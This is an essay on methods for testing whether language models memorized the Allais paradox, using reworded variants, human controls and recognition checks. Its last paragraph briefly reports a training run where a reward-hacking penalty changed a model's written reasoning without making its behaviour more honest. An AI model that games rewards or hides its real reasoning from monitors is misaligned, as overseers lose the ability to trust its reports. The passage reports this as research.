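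Many numbers that seem new are also already in print. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, list the probabilities and payoff ratios from 83 experiments in 30 studies. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, cover another 143 designs for the common-ratio problem. The probabilities in the $600 and $560 items, p = 0.20 and r = 0.05, appear in the first list under at least four research teams, though with different payoff ratios. They also produce a second pair with chances of 25% and 20%, as in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. The items are good enough to explain the method, but an actual test would be better with something like p = 0.17, r = 0.04, x = $6,800 and y = $8,400. These numbers also make the expected values equal, and that pair of probabilities is not in the list of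 83. Since any item stops being new once someone publishes it, it is safest to generate numbers from the recipe shortly before the test.

Some of the best-known variants have a further problem, which shows up when one compares the expected-value gaps.

| Published version | R1 minus S1 | R2 minus S2 | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds | +9 | +9 | Common consequence |
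| Yudkowsky, $24,000 and $27,000 | +$2,206 | +$750 | Common ratio |
| Kahneman, $500,000 and $520,000 | +$9,600 | +$2,200 | Neither |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, has a popular version on the website Read the Sequences, which he calls the Allais paradox with small changes to make the math easier. S1 is $24,000 for certain and R1 is a 33/34 chance of $27,000. S2 is a 34% chance of $24,000 and R2 is a 33% chance of $27,000. The changes make this a common-ratio problem, because R1 has no middle outcome and the second pair is the first with every winning probability multiplied by 0.34. It still tests independence.

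Kahneman's version, which The Decision Lab's *Allais Paradox* repeats from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, is easier to score incorrectly. The first pair is $500,000 for certain against a 98% chance of $520,000, and the second is a 63% chance of $500,000 against a 61% chance of $520,000. Choosing S1 and R2 still violates expected utility, but choosing R1 and S2 doesn't always. Choosing R1 requires u(500,000) to be less than 0.98 u(520,000), and choosing S2 requires it to be more than about 0.968 u(520,000). An agent with an exponent between about 0.52 and 0.82 meets both conditions, so a script that scores every mixed pair as a violation would wrongly mark that agent as irrational.

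### New wording

Rewording keeps the money and the probabilities but changes the sentences. This controls for recall that depends on the standard phrasing, and a tester can check whether the new phrasing is new by searching training data for it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which tests whether models keep track of what they and others know, searched four open training datasets for twelve distinctive phrases from its scenarios. The datasets held about 4.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The twelve phrases were rare or absent, while four common phrases, included to check that the search worked, appeared often. Such a search cannot cover the private data used to train commercial models, and it will miss a problem with the same structure in different words.

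A model may answer a reworded problem differently because it memorized the original or because it is sensitive to wording. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested several models on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. It used the classic wording and an equivalent version set in the sky. Aya-23 35B's score rose from 2.8% on the classic wording to 100% on the new one, while GPT-4o's fell from 96.8% to 75.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 55.2% to 25.6%. Either cause could explain these shifts. Writing at least two new wordings helps separate the two causes. If the model's answers to the new wordings match each other but differ from its answer to the famous version, memory is the more likely cause. If the answers to the new wordings differ just as much from each other, the model is probably reacting to the wording.

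Rewording can also change the problem itself, most seriously when it replaces the probabilities with words. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) analyzes agents whose language has only a few levels of likelihood. If "a small chance" covers both 10% and 11%, then S2 is a small chance of $1 million and R2 is a small chance of $5 million, so R2 is obviously better. S1 can still be the better choice in the first pair, because certainty and near-certainty have different names. The Allais pattern is then consistent, so the reworded problem is no longer a paradox.

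Leaving out the rest of a gamble is a subtler error. "An 11% chance of $1 million" does not specify what happens the other 89% of the time. Most readers will assume the payoff is then zero, but a model could respond as if there were a consolation prize, perhaps for only some of the options. Each option should end with "and nothing otherwise" or an equivalent.

Layout also matters. Splitting S1 into an 11% chance and an 89% chance of $1 million makes the shared part easy to see. Weber (2007) found in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that splitting outcomes this way eliminated the paradox in people. A reworded item that also splits its outcomes therefore differs from the original in both wording and layout.

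### New settings

Resetting moves the choice from gambling to another setting. Suppose an aid agency must choose between two plans for its relief trucks. If we keep the numbers from the $600 item, S1 reaches 480 households for certain, while R1 has a 20% chance of reaching 600 households, a 75% chance of reaching 480 and a 5% chance of reaching none. In the second question, S2 has a 25% chance of reaching 480 households and R2 has a 20% chance of reaching 600, and otherwise the trucks reach nobody. Resetting disguises the problem more than new numbers or wording do, because nothing on the surface resembles a choice between lottery prizes. It also controls for habits that a model has learned only for money. The model may well be more or less cautious about households than about dollars without violating the axiom, which applies to the pair of answers within one setting.

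Realistic settings leave models more room for interpretation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of how induced emotions affect models' judgments and choices, found this when it rewrote its short scenarios to reduce contamination. The effects it measured were most stable in structured choice tasks. Some settings also lead models to refuse. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) put gambles into military scenarios with three options instead of two, partly so that models would not know the specifics. Its results omit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often refused to make the decisions because of its safety guardrails. Relief trucks are less likely to cause refusals, but a tester should still report refusals for each version, because missing answers could otherwise look like an effect of the setting.

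One way a variant can fail is that the model fills in outcomes the prompt leaves open. For example, if a delivery is certain to succeed in the first question but has only a 25% chance in the second, a model might infer that the second is set in a war zone, where failure means dead drivers as well as hungry households. "Nothing" would then be a worse outcome in the second question than in the first, and the two pairs would no longer differ only in the shared part.

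Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, measured this kind of drift in a simpler case. They showed GPT-4o mini grocery products at different prices and asked it to fill in details that should have stayed constant. When the product's price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product. As the price went up, demand in the model's simulated purchases rose and then fell, whereas demand among 991 people fell as usual.

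The obvious remedy is to state the missing details, for instance that the trucks and drivers return safely whatever happens. But Gui and Toubia warn that details spelled out in a prompt become artificially prominent in the model's decision. When Horton and colleagues had models hire a dishwasher, a minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour if the prompt gave no typical wage, and by $1.98 if it gave a typical wage of $12. They note that people fill in gaps too, and treat the issue as a question of how far a result generalizes. Gaps matter more in an Allais item, because a gap that the model fills differently in the two questions can create or hide a violation. It seems best to state the few facts that fix the outcomes, in identical words in both questions.

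Gui and Toubia's solution is to tell the model about the experimental design, which improved the simulations for every model they tested. This is hard to use in an Allais test, because explaining that the two questions differ only in a shared outcome would practically tell the model that its answers should match.

A variant can also fail because the model doubts the word "certain". Real convoys sometimes don't arrive, so a model may discount a promise of guaranteed delivery. Suppose it treats S1 as having a 5% chance of failure but takes R1's stated probabilities at face value. Both options then have a 5% chance of reaching nobody, and the only difference is that R1 has a 20% chance of reaching 600 households instead of 480. R1 is then better for any agent that wants to reach more households, however cautious it is. In general, doubt equal to r, R1's stated chance of failure, is enough to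 make R1 the better option, and in the canonical problem r is only 1%. A cautious model could therefore choose R1 and then S2, the reverse pattern, without violating independence in the problem as it understood it. Doubt that applies equally to all four options, such as a suspicion that the whole program might be canceled, is harmless because it lowers every option's chance of success by the same factor.

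The remaining failure is regret. An official who turned down a guaranteed delivery and then reached nobody will face blame that an official whose plans were all long shots will not. If the model counts that blame as part of the outcome, S1 and R2 can be consistent. Koch and colleagues illustrate the idea with a formula from the economist David Bell, in which an agent values a result at

received + 1 − exp(−λ × (received − forgone)),

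where λ sets the strength of the regret. With λ = 0.003, missing out on $1,000 feels like losing an extra $19 or so, and missing out on $3,000 like losing an extra $8,100. At that strength the agent chooses S1 and R2 in the $3,000 and $4,000 problem, provided that separate draws decide the two gambles.

The tester can use that proviso to rule out regret. In Savage's version of the problem, a single draw of a numbered ticket decides what both options would have paid. In either question, there is nothing to regret on the tickets where the options pay the same, and the possible regrets on the remaining tickets are identical in both questions. An agent with Bell's kind of regret will then give matching answers, so if a model still chooses S1 and R2, regret over the forgone payoff is not the reason. Blame is harder to rule out because onlookers may not care about tickets, so a setting where the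 decision-maker has no public role is safer.

A drawback of tickets is that the problem no longer tests the independence axiom. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that numbered balls or tickets introduce events, which a lottery in the strict sense leaves out. The problem then tests Savage's sure-thing principle, which concerns events in which two options have the same result. The two rules are similar but mathematically distinct, and Baccelli and Mongin note that independence involves more. Tickets also make the shared part of the gambles easier to see. A tester worried about regret could run versions with and without tickets and check whether the answers differ.

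### Crossing the changes

Suppose a model answers R1 and R2 on the canonical problem, and S1 and R2 on a version with new numbers, new wording and a new setting involving relief trucks. The tester can't tell which of these changes mattered. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same mistake in a cultural psychology study that prompted models in Chinese to simulate Chinese subjects and in English to simulate Americans. Any difference could have come from the simulated culture or from the language of the prompt.

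To separate the effects of the three changes, a test can cross them, so that each appears both with and without the others. Old or new numbers, old or new wording, and a setting of money or households make eight versions. With two questions per version and both orders of the options, that comes to 32 prompts, a small number for a language model. Comparing the four versions with old numbers to the four with new ones shows the average effect of changing the numbers, because wording and setting are balanced across the two groups.

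Changing one feature at a time would take fewer prompts but could miss recall altogether. A model may recognize the problem from either the numbers or the phrasing, in which case recall would show only when both are changed. If the tester changed just one, the other would remain as a cue, the answers would stay the same, and the tester would wrongly conclude that memory played no part.

For the comparison to be fair, the new numbers should keep the old threshold. If a variant uses the figures from the $600 item instead of the canonical ones, a mildly cautious agent will switch from R1 and R2 to S1 and S2 for reasons unrelated to recall. The set with $700, $3,500, 30% and 3% avoids this for any agent with utility xᵃ over its winnings, but not for every agent, because a person with savings may treat $700 and $1 million quite differently. The setting must also be plausible with both sets of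 numbers. For example, a national relief program might reach five million households, but a convoy of trucks could not.

A tester who uses only one new setting may mistake its peculiarities for a general effect of changing the setting. Horton and colleagues addressed this problem in a study of price gouging, which asked models to judge a store that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten alternatives (one concerned bread before a holiday) and ten "adversarial" versions meant to change the answers. In all three sets, models playing right-leaning people generally judged the price increases fairer than models playing left-leaning people, although the translations blurred some of the differences. An Allais tester could generate settings in the same way. But the model that writes the items may have learned the paradox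 as well as the model that answers them, and it may reproduce the standard form or alter a payoff. The tester should compute both expected-value gaps for every generated item and check each one for the failures described above before using it.

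## How the same changes affect human choices

A model might choose S1 and R2 on the canonical problem but give matching answers when the prizes shrink from millions to a few dollars. It may have recognized the famous numbers and repeated the usual human answer. But people also become more consistent when the stakes fall, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to do the same. A tester therefore needs to know how much people's answers change between the same two versions before treating a change in the model's answers as a sign of recall.

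### How often people show each pattern

Bertrand Munier, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, reports that about 65% of the colleagues and students who answered Allais's questionnaire chose as Allais expected. Later experiments usually found a lower percentage. The published review by Blavatskyy and colleagues covers 81 experiments from 29 studies. Their manuscript, which prints the full results, lists 83 experiments from 30 studies, apparently because two experiments in Uganda appear twice.

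Of the manuscript's 9,152 pooled pairs of answers, 62% were consistent with expected utility, 23% showed the Allais pattern and 15% showed the reverse. The Allais pattern was significantly more common than the reverse in 38 of the 81 experiments and significantly less common in 16, while the other 27 showed no clear difference. The reverse pattern is rare on the canonical problem, but not on common-consequence problems in general.

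Blavatskyy and colleagues used a regression to estimate how features of an experiment change the chance of each pattern. The table shows their estimates converted to percentage points.

| Change in the experiment | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical instead of real payment | +9.8 | +0.3 |
| Top prize ten times larger, real payment | +10.6 | −0.7 |
| Top prize ten times larger, hypothetical payment | +4.4 | −0.5 |
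| Plain gambles instead of compound or frequency formats | +13.5 | −2.3 |
| Smaller prize closer to the larger one by a tenth of the larger | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| Ratio p/r lower by 1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |

A compound format describes a gamble in stages, and a frequency format describes chances as counts, such as 10 tickets in 100. The manuscript's text reports the effects of stakes for a 1% increase in the prize. That cannot be right, because the regression uses the logarithm of the prize, so the table restates the effects for a tenfold increase.

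The estimate for hypothetical payment is not statistically significant once the regression accounts for similarities among results from the same research team. For the Allais pattern, the effects of stakes, format and the distance between the prizes remain significant. For the reverse pattern, only the effect of p/r remains significant.

### Payment and stakes

In the pooled data, 31% of people facing hypothetical payoffs showed the Allais pattern and 10% showed the reverse. Among people playing for real money, the figures were 16% and 20%. The hypothetical experiments also had much larger prizes, because experimenters can rarely afford to pay out millions, so this comparison can't establish that real money makes people more careful.

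A Dutch experiment in the review separated the effects of stakes and payment by varying only those two and keeping Allais's probabilities and five-to-one prize ratio. Each cell gives the share of participants who showed the Allais pattern, then the share who showed the reverse.

| Participants | $5.7 million top prize, hypothetical | $28 top prize, hypothetical | $28 top prize, real |
|---|---|---|---|
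| General population | 33.9%, 15.5% | 15.4%, 5.8% | 18.5%, 7.1% |
| Students in a laboratory | 28.6%, 7.1% | 5.1%, 0% | 6.8%, 1.4% |

Lowering the stakes cut the Allais pattern by more than half in both groups, while real payment made little difference.

*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test the problem with very large real prizes, using 955 university students in Kenya. The top prize was about $4 in the low-stakes version and about $400, or four to five months' income for a typical participant, in the high-stakes version. People in the real-money groups answered only one of the two questions, so the table again gives the gap between the share choosing S1 and the share choosing S2.

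| Stakes and payment | Chose S1 | Chose S2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

Higher real stakes increased the gap significantly, as Allais would have expected. The low-stakes rows show why small prizes make people look consistent. When only 14.8% choose S1, at most 14.8% can show the Allais pattern. Most people took the riskier option both times, as would a model comparing expected values. A variant with small prizes can therefore make a human-like model look more rational even if the model has no memory of the original problem.

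Language models never receive the money, so the natural comparison is with people answering hypothetical questions at the same stated stakes. The Kenyan results give some evidence that such answers are meaningful. On both questions, the share of safe choices under high real stakes was closer to the share under high hypothetical stakes than to the share under low real stakes. The evidence is weaker for the gap between the two questions. Compared with the gap under high real stakes, the gap was off by 6.7 points under high hypothetical stakes and by about 14 under low real stakes, but Gneezy and colleagues could not rule out that the two were equally far off.

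### Probabilities and prizes

In the canonical problem, p is ten times r. S2 therefore wins 11% of the time and R2 10%, which look almost the same, and people tend to choose the bigger prize. If p and r are equal, S2, the safer option, is twice as likely to win as R2 and becomes much more attractive. Experiments in which p and r were equal or nearly equal produced the most reverse patterns. In one by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, with p = 0.20 and r = 0.25, 56.2% of people showed the reverse pattern and only 3.2% the Allais pattern.

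The Allais pattern is also more common when the prizes are closer in size. Chinn-Ping Fan ran two versions with Allais's probabilities and real money, with a top prize of about $6. The pattern appeared in 4.0% of people when the smaller prize was 20% of the larger, and in 27.2% when it was 90%. Bringing the prizes closer together makes R1 less tempting, so more people choose S1, and some of them still choose R2.

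This complicates writing variants, because moving the prizes closer together is also the best way to distinguish a cautious model from one that compares expected values. The $600 item in the previous section differs from the canonical problem in three ways. Going by the regression, its smaller stakes should lower the Allais pattern among people by about 17 points, its closer prizes should raise it by about 13, and its lower ratio of p to r should raise the reverse pattern by about 7. A tester who saw the Allais rate barely change could wrongly conclude that people ignore all three differences.

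Even in the variant with prizes of $700 and $3,500, which keeps both ratios at their canonical values, the lower stakes should reduce the Allais pattern among people by about 14 points. These forecasts are rough because they apply average effects from very different experiments to a single item, but the predicted changes are too large to assume that the human rate stays the same.

A zero payoff may also influence people's choices. Stecher and coauthors (2020) argue that people make the Allais choices because they dislike receiving nothing. In laboratory experiments, they found little evidence that certainty itself attracts people. If so, replacing "nothing" with a small consolation prize could change people's answers, even though the independence axiom still applies.

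In a companion review of 39 articles with 14,909 observations, Blavatskyy and colleagues found that results on the common-ratio problem also vary systematically with experimental design.

### Showing the shared outcome

Format can change the results even when every payoff and probability stays the same. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, 43.6% of people showed the Allais pattern on the basic version and 6.8% showed the reverse. When he presented the same million-dollar gambles in three steps, the figures were 10.8% and 17.0%. Some formats have a smaller effect. In one of Paul Carlin's experiments, the Allais pattern fell only from 37.0% to 33.8%.

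Savage gave up his own Allais choices after arranging the prizes by ticket number. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, tested a similar layout on 137 students. Each student made 100 choices. A die roll selected one of them, and a draw of numbered tickets determined its payout. In this aligned layout, each column compared payoffs that had the same probability, and the shared outcome had its own column. The ordinary layout listed each gamble's payoffs and probabilities compactly. The table gives the share choosing the riskier option in four common-consequence problems.

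| Problem | Ordinary layout: R1 | Ordinary layout: R2 | Aligned layout: R1 | Aligned layout: R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 61% | 41% | 22% |
| B | 50% | 77% | 41% | 34% |
| C | 44% | 61% | 46% | 26% |
| D | 51% | 75% | 50% | 34% |

In the ordinary layout, people took more risk in the second question, which is the Allais pattern at group level, but in the aligned layout they took less. Aligning the columns made matching answers more common in all four problems. Among the people who still gave mixed answers, however, the reverse pattern was significantly more common than the Allais pattern in three of the four. Leland and colleagues know of no theory that predicts this.

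Their layout differs from Savage's only in that the students drew from a different bag depending on which option they had chosen, whereas in Savage's version a single ticket decides what both options pay. The effect therefore came from the layout and not from any link between the two payoffs. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, point out that recent experiments on linked payoffs, including some on the Allais problem, did not control for the effect of splitting outcomes into separate events. A model test that uses tickets to rule out regret can have the same problem. Adding a third version, with aligned columns but separate draws, would show how much of any change comes from the layout alone.

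### Violations of more basic axioms

An Allais test usually assumes that people obey the other axioms of expected utility theory. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all of them together. The ordering axiom requires a person to be able to compare any two options (completeness) and to prefer A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C (transitivity). Monotonicity requires them to prefer one gamble to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some.

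Students at two California universities each made 50 investment decisions, dividing a budget among three securities. Each security paid out in one of three equally likely states, and the prices varied between decisions. Buying more of an expensive security than of a cheap one violates monotonicity, because swapping the two quantities would give the same chances of the same payoffs for less money.

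Dembo and colleagues then calculated how far they would have to shrink a student's budgets before the choices fitted a given theory. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and a score of 0.95 means shrinking every budget by 5% is enough. Each student received three scores, for increasingly strict requirements.

| Requirement | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Choices fit some ordering that favors more money | 63.1% |
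| The ordering also respects monotonicity | 28.0% |
| The choices also fit expected utility | 16.1% |

At this threshold, 72% of students failed even without the independence requirement, and only about 12% failed because of it. For 85.1% of students, the shortfall from ordering and monotonicity was larger than the further shortfall from expected utility. A statistical test on each student's choices confirmed the difference for 84.5%.

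This means that a pair of mixed answers may come from a more general inconsistency. A tester can check by adding a few pairs in which one gamble is better on every count. If a model often picks the worse one, its Allais pattern is poor evidence of a specific problem with independence. The investment results do not make the Allais pattern rare or unimportant, because the task was not designed to provoke violations of independence, as Allais's questions were, and the method attributes to independence only what the other axioms leave unexplained.

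Those extra questions need equally careful formatting. In the experiment by Leland and colleagues, people chose the plainly worse gamble between 57% and 81% of the time in the ordinary layout, but only 2% or 3% of the time when aligned columns made the difference easy to see.

### Using people as a control

The safest rule is to give people every version the model receives, with the same wording, layout and stated stakes. About 150 people per version are enough to detect a fall from 34% to 20% in the share who show the Allais pattern, if each person answers both questions and the tester accepts the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference.

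A change in the model's answers is no evidence of recall if people's answers change about as much. Recall becomes more plausible if the model's answers change where people's do not, although the model may instead be sensitive to wording. A lack of change can also be suspicious. When the top prize drops to $28, most people choose R1 and R2. A model that still chooses S1 and R2 may be applying the textbook description of human behavior to any problem with the structure of an Allais problem.

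Without new human data, a tester should compare only versions that match on the features known to affect people's choices. This is fairly easy when only the numbers change. For example, x = $1.3 million, y = $6.5 million, p = 0.20 and r = 0.02 keep p/r at 10 and x/y at 0.2, as in the canonical problem. The stakes are also similar, so there is little reason to expect people to answer very differently. For other combinations, the public data that Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2020) deposited with their review can help find the closest human experiment.

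Matching payoffs is much harder in new settings, because there is no exchange rate between households reached by relief trucks and a million dollars. The review includes one experiment that presented the problem as an everyday farming decision, using Allais's probabilities. It found the Allais pattern in 12.2% of people and the reverse in 11.1%, far from the usual results with millions of dollars. The top payoff was also much smaller, at about $68,000, so the farm setting may not be the cause of the difference. The baseline for a variant with relief trucks can only come from testing that variant on people.

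## Checking whether a model recognizes the problem

If a model's answers change between the original problem and a disguised variant while people's answers stay the same, recall is a plausible cause. A tester can check for recall more directly by testing whether the model recognizes either version. These checks are easy to overinterpret, because a model can have learned several things about the Allais problem.

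### Three levels of contamination

Training data may contain the problem's text, the answer most people give, and the rule that the two choices should match. A model can use any one of these without the others.

| In the training data | What a model could do with it | Do new numbers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's text | Quote the problem and repeat the answer printed beside it | Yes |
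| The answer most people give | Choose S1 and R2 on anything that resembles an Allais problem | No |
| The rule that the choices should match | Choose a matching pair on anything that resembles an Allais problem | No |

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* used new scenarios in place of familiar text, but the models had presumably still read about the finding being tested, that people's appetite for risk depends on how a choice is framed. In another condition, the study replaced all the natural language with a purely mathematical expression of the decision. Doing the same in an Allais test would probably make the problem easier to recognize, since textbooks usually print it as a bare list of payoffs and probabilities.

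The $560 item and the look-alike problem can reveal the other two levels only in a model that doesn't check the payoffs. A model that has learned the rule and applies it only where it fits will pass both. No rewritten problem can distinguish that model from one that would have been consistent without training on text about the Allais problems.

### Originals and rewrites of other famous problems

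Researchers have compared the original and reworded versions of several other well-known problems. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced the test that later studies build on. They define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when some words change but the logic stays the same.

Their main example is the Linda problem. Linda studied philosophy, cares about social justice and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Many people pick the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Jiang and colleagues gave models new problems of this type, each preceded by a solved example. When they changed the name in the example from Linda to Bob, every model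 became less accurate.

To rule out chance, they compared matched pairs of prompts and counted only the pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. If b pairs were right only in the original and c only in the rewrite, the test statistic is

z = (c − b) / √(b + c).

With 20 pairs of the first kind and 5 of the second, z is −3, which would rarely happen by chance. The method requires a prediction about the direction of the effect, and fame does not always improve accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues replaced Taylor Swift with an unknown person named Lauren in questions about a concert tour, accuracy rose, apparently because the singer's real career had distracted the models.

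A more recent result looks like a clear case of memorization. Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* that it answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 responses. On an edited version, which also asked about a person's occupation and membership in an activist group, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

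Two of their other results complicate this interpretation. Jev also solved nine reflection puzzles, short questions with a tempting wrong answer, in all 500 attempts at each. Six were originals and three were adaptations, so Jev could solve at least some rewritten problems. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more conjunction scenarios, none of them famous. Jev was wrong in 54% of responses overall, but it was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. A random pair of these scenarios has a 23% chance of containing one that Jev always solved and one that it never solved. The contrast between the original and the edited problem could therefore have come from ordinary differences in wording. Five hundred responses to one edited problem give a precise measure of Jev's performance on that problem, but very little evidence about edited problems in general. Imperatrice and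 colleagues also write that the contrast does not establish memorization.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight pairs of models, one in each pair with explicit reasoning and one without. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones. This gap does not measure recall, because the two sets contain different problems and intuition is less reliable on the second set.

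In a separate comparison from the same study that does bear on recall, Avena and colleagues hid the probabilistic structure of classic paradoxes in new stories. The models were almost perfect on the originals, except for Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by over 20% on average on the disguised versions. The models without explicit reasoning did worst.

Even this figure is only a rough guide to how much the models relied on memory. Some stronger models named the source problem despite the disguise, which would make the drop too small. A new story can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory, which would make the drop too large. Avena and colleagues excluded their version of the two-envelope paradox because of this.

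One of their rewrites works like an Allais look-alike. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching. In the rewrite, the three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep, and a sheep for which a billionaire would pay a great deal. The contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it and reveals the ordinary one. The host was certain to reveal it if the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, but had only a 50% chance of doing so if the contestant had picked the car. Keeping the first door therefore wins two times out of three. Several models still recommended switching, which is hard to explain without some memory of the classic solution.

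### Why the comparison with Allais is limited

All these tests count correct answers, but an Allais pair has no correct answer. A model that chooses R1 and R2 on the original and S1 and S2 on a rewrite has made no mistake on either. It may be more cautious about the new payoffs. Jiang and colleagues assume that a capable reasoner reaches the same conclusion however the problem is presented, but expected utility theory requires consistency only within each pair.

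A tester can adapt the method by scoring each pair of answers as matching or mixed. The test has to allow for a change in either direction, because recall can shift the score one way if the model remembers the rule and the other way if it remembers the usual human answer. If a model recalls the rule on some items and the human answer on others, the two effects can cancel and hide the recall in the total.

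Jev's results on framing are a closer parallel. In these problems, a sure outcome and a gamble have the same expected value, so neither choice is wrong. But the choice should not depend on whether the question describes the outcomes as gains or losses. People tend to take the sure outcome for gains and gamble for losses. Jev almost always chose the sure outcome, so its choices look unaffected by the framing, but its probabilities changed. In the original problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave the gamble by about 34 percentage points. In the edited version, the same change lowered it by about 11.

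Jev therefore moved in the human direction only on the famous problem, as a model with a stored human answer would. The evidence is still only one original and one rewrite, the same weakness as in the conjunction result. An Allais test should record the probability the model assigns to each option, where available, because memory might shift these probabilities without changing the final choice.

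### Continuing a truncated problem

A tester can check whether a model has learned the text of the problem by giving it the beginning and asking it to continue. The excerpt should stop where arithmetic does not determine what comes next. Anyone can complete "a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and" with a 1% chance of nothing, so it is better to stop after the first pair of gambles. If the model then writes a second pair with chances of 11% and 10%, it has almost certainly learned the problem. The test also works for a disguised variant. If the model sees only the first pair of the $600 item and continues with chances of 25% and 20%, it has identified the structure behind the new numbers.

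The check needs a realistic baseline. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) removed one word from each of 513 questions in MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked six models to restore it. The models supplied the exact word 47.4% of the time on average. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes a random guess from the whole vocabulary. But the rest of a sentence usually narrows the guess to a few words, so a model could do far better than chance without having seen the question. A better baseline is the model's success on unpublished questions, which an Allais tester can measure by writing new gambles and cutting them off at the same point.

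Golchin and Surdeanu, in *Data Contamination Quiz*, turn the task into a multiple-choice question. The model has to pick the original passage from a list that also contains three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, plus the option "none of these". Because models tend to favor certain positions, Golchin and Surdeanu first run the quiz with four altered versions and no original. They then put the original in the positions that the model rarely chose. Their lower estimate of contamination corrects for chance:

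κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the model picks the position with the original in it, and pₑ is how often it picked the same position without the original. If these are 60% and 10%, κ is about 0.56. The quiz detected more contamination than asking models to reproduce the text, partly because a one-letter answer gets past filters that stop models from reproducing copyrighted passages.

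Their quizzes cover whole datasets, with around 100 passages each, whereas a single Allais item gives only one question. Hundreds of authors have restated the Allais problem, so it has no single original wording in English. A tester could build a quiz from many published versions, but a model might have memorized one and not another.

A successful continuation shows that the model has stored the wording or, for a disguised variant, the structure, but not that this memory influenced its choice. Failure is weaker evidence because a filter may have blocked the text, or the model may have lost the exact words but retained the usual answer and the rule.

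### Asking for the source

A tester can ask the model whether it knows where a problem comes from. The question belongs in a new session, after the model has made its choices, because mentioning a famous experiment can change the behavior the test is meant to measure.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, showed this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer about which line matches a reference line in length, and then the participant answers. About a third of participants go along with the group. Bose gave language models a text version. When the prompt presented it as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it followed the group in 83.3% of trials. In some of these trials, it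 stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer instead. Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models, so a tester cannot assume that the effect will be as large in another model, or that it will appear at all.

The tester should ask a neutral question, such as "Does this resemble a problem you know, and if so which?", because "Is this the Allais paradox?" supplies the answer. Even with neutral wording, a model might name Allais whenever it sees two pairs of gambles, so the tester should ask the same question about the look-alike and a few ordinary gambles. If the model names Allais for those as well, its naming Allais for the disguised variant is weak evidence that it recognized the problem.

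If a model names the source of the variant but not of the control items, the disguise has failed for that model. This shows that the model can identify the problem when asked, but not that it did so while choosing. If the model repeatedly fails to name a source, it is less likely to have recognized the problem while choosing, because recognizing a problem unprompted is harder than identifying it when asked. But the model could still apply the matching rule to any two related gambles without connecting the rule to Allais.

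### Searching the written reasoning

The text a reasoning model writes before answering can provide evidence of whether it recognized the problem while choosing. A tester can search this text for "Allais" and related terms such as "independence axiom", "common consequence", "certainty effect" and "paradox". A person should read the matches, because the name also appears in sentences such as "this isn't the Allais paradox, since the payoffs differ".

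A genuine match is the best available evidence that a model recognized the problem, but it doesn't show whether recognition affected the answer. A model may mention Allais and then choose by calculating expected values, as it would have done anyway. The text after the name can help show whether recognition had an effect. If the model writes "so my answers must match" and changes its second choice, the rule probably influenced that choice.

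The absence of a match is much weaker evidence. In October 2026 Google reported a case in which training changed what a model wrote in its reasoning without making its behavior more honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

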